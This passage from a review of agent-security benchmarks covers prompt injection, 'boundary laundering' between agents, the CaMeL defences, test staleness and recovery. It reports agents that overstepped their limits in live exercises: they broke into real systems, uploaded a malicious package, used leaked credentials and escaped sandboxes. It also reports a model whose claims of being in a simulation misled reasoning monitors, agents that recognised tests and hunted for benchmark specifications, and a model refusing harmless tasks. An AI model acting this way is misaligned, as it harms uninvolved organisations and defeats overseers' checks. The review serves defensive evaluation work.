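Developers also test longer conversations, though these tests often treat the user as the attacker. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate sections for static jailbreaks, multi-turn jailbreaks and prompt injection. OpenAI describes Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer sequences of actions. In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, but did about as well as Mythos 5 over several turns. Single-turn and multi-turn results can therefore change independently between models.

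The number of attempts and the length of a conversation don't show whether an attack can survive in memory. An attacker might get 200 attempts, each in a fresh session with nothing carried over. Readers could compare a system card with MemoryDojo or Trojan Hippo only if the card stated what the agent remembered and how many sessions the testers ran after planting the text.

### Thousands of attacks that repeat one idea

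A large set of attacks can contain very few different ones. In the Gray Swan competition, one participant submitted 63 successful attacks that were minor variations on a single template. The template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. The organizers had removed exact duplicates, but a small change in wording was enough for an attack to count as new.

He and colleagues studied the consequences for training. They used two existing automated attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the same small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75 per cent of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39 per cent and produced 4,282. The researchers then retrained a copy of the model on each set of attacks and tested both copies against three unfamiliar attacks.

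The copy trained on the larger collection was easier to hijack. The most successful of the three attacks worked on it in 47.5 per cent of cases, compared with 27.5 per cent for the other copy. He and colleagues attribute this partly to repetition. Once an automated attacker finds a strategy that works, it tends to reuse it in different words, so retraining on thousands of versions may fix only one weakness. Both attackers had checks intended to encourage variety, but these measured differences in wording rather than strategy.

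Those percentages represent 19 and 11 hijacked cases out of 40, so chance could account for a fair part of the gap. Zorz notes that the same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups tested by He and colleagues. That makes the pattern more credible, though in the fourth set-up the larger collection didn't produce the weaker defence.

The experiment was about training sets, but repetition would distort a test in a similar way. Suppose 900 of a test's 1,000 attacks reword one strategy, and the other 100 are divided equally between ten more. An agent that resists only the common strategy would have an attack success rate of just 10 per cent, even though an attacker could succeed every time by using any of the other ten.

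Testers could reduce this problem by reporting results for each strategy as well as for each attack, but they would first have to agree on what counts as a different strategy. Dziemian and colleagues used language models to label the attacks in their competition and reduced nearly 1,000 groups to 27 strategies, some of which still overlapped slightly. Another team might reasonably have ended up with 15 or 50, which would change the rates per strategy.

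### Keeping a test up to date

Even a varied set of attacks becomes less useful with age. Developers can train their models on published attacks, and new products can be attacked in new ways. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks et al., 2026) compares today's fixed benchmarks to old datasets for detecting network intrusions, which researchers kept using for more than a decade although the data was obsolete within two years.

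Their paper is mainly about agents that do security work, such as finding software flaws, rather than agents under attack. In their example, a benchmark from 2024 asks agents to find known flaws in real programs. By 2026, descriptions of those flaws are public, and a model may have learned the answers in training. Similarly, an agent whose developer has trained it on old prompt injections can get a low attack success rate when tested against them without being much better at resisting new attacks.

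Abdelnabi and colleagues propose treating a security benchmark like a consumer price index. Statisticians measure prices with a representative basket of goods, which they update as buying habits change. A benchmark's maintainers would similarly update a representative set of tasks as systems and threats change. For attacks on agents, this could mean adding a new type of memory once many products use it and dropping an attack that no current product is exposed to.

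Gray Swan's competition already works somewhat like this. Dziemian and colleagues planned to repeat it with new scenarios and the latest models, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026. Gray Swan has also organized a three-week public contest against the agent harnesses that companies use in their products. These harnesses are closer to what an attacker would face than a model in a purpose-built scenario.

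Scores from a changing test aren't directly comparable over time. Suppose agent A has an attack success rate of 10 per cent in one round, and agent B has the same rate in the next. B could be equally secure, or the second round could have been harder. If the organizers also run A in the second round and its rate rises to 30 per cent, B is more secure than A against the newer attacks. This comparison works only while A is still available, and developers often retire models within a year or two.

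Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest a compromise: one set of tasks stays fixed, for comparisons over time, and a second set changes. The fixed tasks would still become familiar, so a falling attack success rate on them could mean better security or greater familiarity with the tasks. A large gap between an agent's results on the two sets would suggest that familiarity was responsible.

Keeping the attacks secret slows this down but makes the results harder for outsiders to check. Secrecy may also not be enough for capable agents with internet access. Abdelnabi and colleagues cite tests on BrowseComp, a benchmark for finding obscure information online, in which agents that had processed about 30 million tokens began to recognize that they were being tested and searched for the benchmark's specification. The researchers recommend hiding random marker values in test materials where an honest agent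 has no reason to look. If an agent repeats one, the testers know it has seen something it shouldn't have, and they can discard the score.

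## What is still missing, and what would a common test need?

Adding new attacks keeps a test current only for the parts of an agent that the test already covers. Public benchmarks still largely leave out messages between agents, feedback that an agent writes for itself, tasks as long as the ones agents now do, real tools, and recovery after a successful attack. Researchers have started work on all of these except self-written feedback.

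### Messages between agents

In some systems, an orchestrator receives the user's request and passes parts of it to sub-agents, each with its own tools. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) introduces MultiAgentDojo, a benchmark for such systems. It keeps AgentDojo's tasks and attacker goals but divides the tools in each environment among two to four sub-agents. In the office suite, for example, one handles email, another the calendar and another the files. The agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as they did in AgentDojo.

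Peters-Gill and colleagues used MultiAgentDojo to test CaMeL, a defence that separates planning from reading. One model sees only the user's request and writes a program that fixes which tools the agent may call. A second model reads emails, web pages and other untrusted text but can't call tools. Planted text can change a value in the program, such as the wording of a summary, but it can't add a new step.

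This protection can fail when one CaMeL agent passes text to another. Suppose a user asks the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack, and an attacker has planted an instruction in the applicant database. The database agent and the orchestrator both treat the text as untrusted data. The orchestrator then includes the summary in its request to a notification agent, which treats the whole request as its user's words and emails the applicants' details to the attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They prove that, under mild assumptions about what users can ask for, every system of this type with at least two agents has this weakness if any of its tools returns untrusted data.

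The proposed solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents separately, so the receiving agent's planner never reads the data. The table compares systems with no CaMeL, with CaMeL in each agent separately, and with multi-CaMeL. Each cell gives the attack success rate, then the share of ordinary tasks completed when there is no attack, both in per cent.

| Model | No CaMeL | Separate CaMeL | Multi-CaMeL |
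|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5 / 69.1 | 0.0 / 53.6 | 0.0 / 52.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0 / 86.6 | 0.0 / 73.2 | 0.0 / 66.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1 / 78.4 | 0.5 / 38.1 | 0.0 / 24.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6 / 76.3 | 0.4 / 42.3 | 0.0 / 26.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1 / 27.8 | 0.0 / 13.4 | 0.0 / 7.2 |

Averaged over the five models, the attack success rate fell from 12.9 per cent to 0.2 per cent with separate CaMeL and to zero with multi-CaMeL. Multi-CaMeL stopped about nine more of the 4,745 attacks than separate CaMeL did, all of them using boundary laundering. The difference might be larger against attackers who targeted the boundary, since the attacks tested came from a benchmark with only one agent.

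How much utility the strongest models lose, which Peters-Gill and colleagues describe as modest, depends on the benchmark. With multi-CaMeL, GPT-5.5 lost 20.6 percentage points on MultiAgentDojo and 8.0 on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks. Fable 5 lost 16.5 and 20.5 points. GPT-4.1 failed more than two-thirds of the MultiAgentDojo tasks it could otherwise do. Most failures occurred because a CaMeL agent has to commit to a plan before it sees any data, so it can't add a step if, for example, an email reveals that the job needs one.

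MultiAgentDojo covers only systems in which each sub-agent takes orders from a single agent above it. It has no agents that talk as equals or share a memory. The malicious text always enters through a tool, so the benchmark doesn't test what happens when an attacker controls one of the agents. AgentLAB doesn't test this either, because Jiang and colleagues allow only the user or the environment to be the adversary.

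### Feedback that an agent writes for itself

Some agents review their own work and use the review in later steps. After a failed booking, for instance, an agent might note what went wrong and what to try next. If an attacker's text influenced that note, the agent may later treat the note as its own conclusion. Shahriar and colleagues found no published attack or benchmark that used this method.

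The closest evidence comes from tests of memory. In Agent Security Bench, the attacker supplies the bad plan, so the test doesn't show whether the agent would write one itself. In MemoryDojo, some agents wrote their own records of obeying a planted instruction, but the benchmark wasn't designed to isolate the effect of those records.

Peters-Gill and colleagues anticipate a similar problem for sub-agents that keep a history of earlier requests. The history may contain text derived from untrusted data, so they recommend keeping it out of later requests. An agent that kept all its reviews out of later requests would lose much of the benefit of writing them.

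A test could save the agent's review, remove the malicious source, and check whether the review alone changes the agent's next decision. It would also need to compare the result with that of a review from a clean run, because agents can draw bad conclusions even without an attacker.

### Tasks as long as real ones

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the time horizons of the best public models at up to 27 hours. They work at METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. The limits of current attack tests are in different units:

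| Source | Longest case | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | 2 | Steps in the attacker's instruction |
| AgentDojo | 18 | Tool calls in one user task |
| AgentLAB | 20 | Turns in one attack |
| MemoryDojo | 60 | Sessions |
| Trojan Hippo | 100 | Harmless sessions before the attack gets its chance |
| METR's time horizon | 27 | Hours that a skilled person would need |

A time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent runs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in human working time, that a model is expected to complete half the time. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. If an agent were five times faster, a task that takes a person 27 hours would take it about five and a half. The running time still doesn't determine the number of tool calls, because one agent may write a whole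 program in a single call while another takes twenty.

Many short tasks don't add up to a long one. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because different people could do them in parallel. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. MemoryDojo's 60 sessions can show whether a planted instruction survives in memory for a long time, but not whether an attacker could gradually mislead an agent during hours of connected work.

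Agents sometimes work for that long. In the cybersecurity tests that led to Anthropic's 2026 security incidents, each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Because this counts the agent's own time, it is more relevant to testers than METR's figure, but it comes from only seven runs, all of which went wrong.

Long tests are expensive. METR runs each of its tasks six times, for about 1,000 runs, which usually takes at least one to two weeks. An attack benchmark also has to combine the tasks with different attacker goals, which adds more runs. If each of MultiAgentDojo's 949 attack cases took an agent five hours, running every case once would take 4,745 hours of agent time, not counting repeats or runs without an attack. Testers can finish sooner by running cases in parallel, but they still have to pay for all the agent time.

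Test designers could save time by starting the agent partway through a task, as the Gray Swan competition did with its prewritten conversations, but this leaves out anything the attacker might have done earlier. Running fewer long tasks from start to finish would avoid this problem but make the success rates less precise.

The target is also moving quickly. Kinniment and colleagues report that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continued for a year, they would grow by a factor of

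2^(12 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 10

so a test that matched today's longest tasks would soon look short.

### Real tools and the danger of live tests

A test with simulated tools misses some of the failures that occur with real software, and it may also change how an agent behaves if the agent thinks it is in a simulation. Anthropic recreated one of its security incidents to test newer models. Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. But the two newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about what the result implies for real systems.

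Testing on live systems can harm people who have nothing to do with the test. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real organizations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software, and 15 systems installed it. The model then used credentials leaked from one of those systems to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the exercise's fictional target.

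These incidents don't measure vulnerability to long-horizon attacks, because nobody had hijacked the agents and they were supposed to be attacking something. They do show what could go wrong in a live test, since an agent that obeyed a planted instruction might send real data to a stranger. The incidents were also hard to find. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a set that included the fourth incident, and Anthropic later scanned about 481 million.

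Anthropic believes that closing the internet connection would have prevented these four incidents, but doing so may not be enough in other cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) notes OpenAI's July disclosure that several of its models broke out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 still took unauthorized actions in a UK AI Security Institute test where it was deliberately given internet access.

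The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA addresses several of these problems. It recommends limiting agents to a list of approved network addresses where possible, sending their traffic through a monitored gateway, and being able to stop them quickly. It also advises organizations to expect agents to find misconfigurations, and to test their controls before relying on them. Finally, it recommends telling agents exactly what is in scope, which none of the instructions in Anthropic's four incidents did.

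These measures make a test less realistic, because an agent with a short list of approved addresses can't reach the open web. Testers could instead run real software inside a sealed network, with invented data and passwords that work nowhere else. They would then see how the real tools fail, but would still have to imitate the people and websites outside.

### Recovery after a successful attack

MemSecBench tests repair before the agent has acted on the malicious memory, but in practice some of the harm may already have happened. In the expense report example, deleting the rule about Harbor Clearing would correct the next summary but not those the user had already sent to the finance department.

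*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) sets a higher standard for recovery. The system should be able to find the contaminated information, isolate it, rebuild what it affected, and stop it from returning. The information could return from a backup made after the attack or from another agent that has a copy. A test that ended once the agent had deleted the original memory would miss both routes.

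A fuller test of recovery would let the agent work for several sessions after the attack, then measure how long the repair took, how many useful memories survived, and how many of the agent's actions could be reversed. The last figure might be low even after an excellent repair, because some actions, such as leaking a document, can't be undone.

### Requirements for testing a defence

Matsuoka recommends evaluating defences for agents in at least five ways:

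- **Adaptive attackers.** The attacker should know how the defence works and design attacks to beat it.
- **Utility.** The defence should leave the agent able to do its legitimate work, or people will switch it off or make broad exceptions to it.
- **Complete mediation.** Every route by which the agent can act should go through the same security check, including shell commands, background processes and repeated attempts.
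- **Persistence.** The test should cover restarts, shortened memories, synchronized profiles, restored backups and reinfection by other agents.
- **Recovery.** The system should be able to remove the contamination and keep it out.

Existing tests meet some of these requirements. Trojan Hippo has an attacker who prepares for each defence, and it measures performance on ordinary work as well as security. MemoryDojo follows an attack over many sessions, and MemSecBench covers part of recovery.

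Complete mediation is harder to test, because a benchmark with a fixed set of tools can't reveal a route that its designers left out. CaMeL, for example, had two flaws that other researchers found. It could leak information when it retried a failed program, and it sometimes treated a value as trusted even though untrusted data had influenced it indirectly. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that multi-CaMeL, which doesn't retry failed programs, still has the second flaw. It nevertheless had an attack success rate of zero on all five models, so a perfect score on a fixed benchmark doesn't prove that a defence covers every route.

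Matsuoka also recommends recording four outcomes separately: the agent recognized the attack, the agent refused the instruction, an outside control blocked the action, and the system recovered without loss. If the attacker has compromised the model or its context, only the last two remain reliable. An attack success rate would count a refusal and a blocked action as the same result, although a refusal depends on the model's judgement and might not happen next time.

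A monitor outside the agent can also be misled if it relies on the agent's explanation. When Anthropic ran new monitors on the records of its incidents, those that read the models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 case. The model had repeatedly claimed to be in a simulation, and its reasoning persuaded them. Anthropic's live blocking monitors did reliably catch the behaviour.

A common test should report what each defence prevents the agent from doing alongside attack success rates, so that companies can consider both when choosing a defence. Matsuoka illustrates this with AgentWorm, an attack that spreads from agent to agent. Running the agents in a sandbox, which restricts what they can reach on the computer, reduced the full attack's success rate to zero, but none of the 82 public configurations that researchers could read had the sandbox turned on. A written warning to the agent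 preserved more of its functions but reduced attack success only from 65 to 37 per cent.

For detectors, Matsuoka asks for false-positive rates at a realistic frequency of attacks. Suppose one input in 10,000 is malicious, and a detector catches 90 per cent of malicious inputs and flags 1 per cent of harmless ones. In 10,000 inputs, it would raise about 100 false alarms and, on average, 0.9 real ones, so more than 99 per cent of its alarms would be false. In a benchmark where half the inputs are malicious, about 99 per cent of the same detector's alarms would be real.

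### Should there be one standard test?

A common test would let buyers compare two agents without repeating every experiment and let researchers tell whether a new defence was better than an old one. There are three main arguments against a common test.

Agents may differ too much for one test to suit them all. An assistant that summarises email and a coding agent that can delete files have different tools, memories and attackers. MemSecBench found that the same memory system can be safer in one agent and more dangerous in another. A single score could therefore reward an agent for resisting attacks it would never face.

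Researchers could standardize how results are reported instead of the whole test. Shahriar, Baek and their colleagues propose rules that apply to any agent, such as stating the denominator of every success rate. These rules make results easier to interpret, but they can't make two different tests equally hard.

Another reply is to share some parts of a test and vary the rest. Jiang and colleagues built AgentLAB from separate components for the agent, environment, task and attack, so a tester can replace one and keep the others. MultiAgentDojo kept AgentDojo's tasks and attacker goals but changed the arrangement of agents, so researchers could directly compare ordinary performance in the two. A common test could work the same way, with a core for every agent and extra modules for those that have persistent memory, spend money or direct other agents. Buyers could then compare agents on the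 modules they care about, but agents tested on different modules would still have no overall ranking.

Developers might also train their models to pass the test, and models may already recognize some benchmarks. Fable 5 refused 52 of MultiAgentDojo's 97 harmless tasks, and Peters-Gill and colleagues suspect that it associated the AgentDojo environment with attacks. It can't have refused all 52 in every set-up, because it completed 67 tasks without CaMeL. A model that refuses tasks because it recognizes a test will probably look safer and less useful than it would in ordinary use.

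Testers can make this harder by holding back some cases. METR keeps some of its tasks private, chooses each model's harness on a small development set, and measures the model on a separate, larger set. An agent security test could do the same and also replace its cases regularly, as Abdelnabi and colleagues propose. But new cases in a familiar environment might not be enough. If Fable 5 recognized AgentDojo's fictional companies and tools, it could also have recognized them in a new task, so the environments would need to change too.

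Someone also has to hold the private test cases. The October guidance encourages companies to work with independent auditors, but *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports criticism that Anthropic and OpenAI rely too heavily on a small group of research organizations, including METR. A standard run by one such organization would raise the same concern, and that organization might not have the staff to test every product.

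The last argument is that criminals could use published attacks. Organizers can respond with a staged release, publishing only the less dangerous attacks, as Gray Swan did after its competition. This protects current products, but outsiders can't inspect the attacks that matter most for strong models.

Openness has benefits too. Anthropic published the full transcript of the Mythos 5 incident so others could build on its analysis. Peters-Gill and colleagues released MultiAgentDojo's environments and code, which lets other teams repeat their experiments or add stronger attacks.

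Deciding what to publish is harder for long-horizon tests because they need attackers that can adapt. A fixed attack text often stops working when developers update their models, but an automated attacker can write a new one. The maintainers of a common test could publish the environments, scoring rules and results, and let only vetted testers use the strongest attackers. Companies that sell agents could then repeat most of the test themselves, but would need a vetted tester for the part that best represents a determined attacker.
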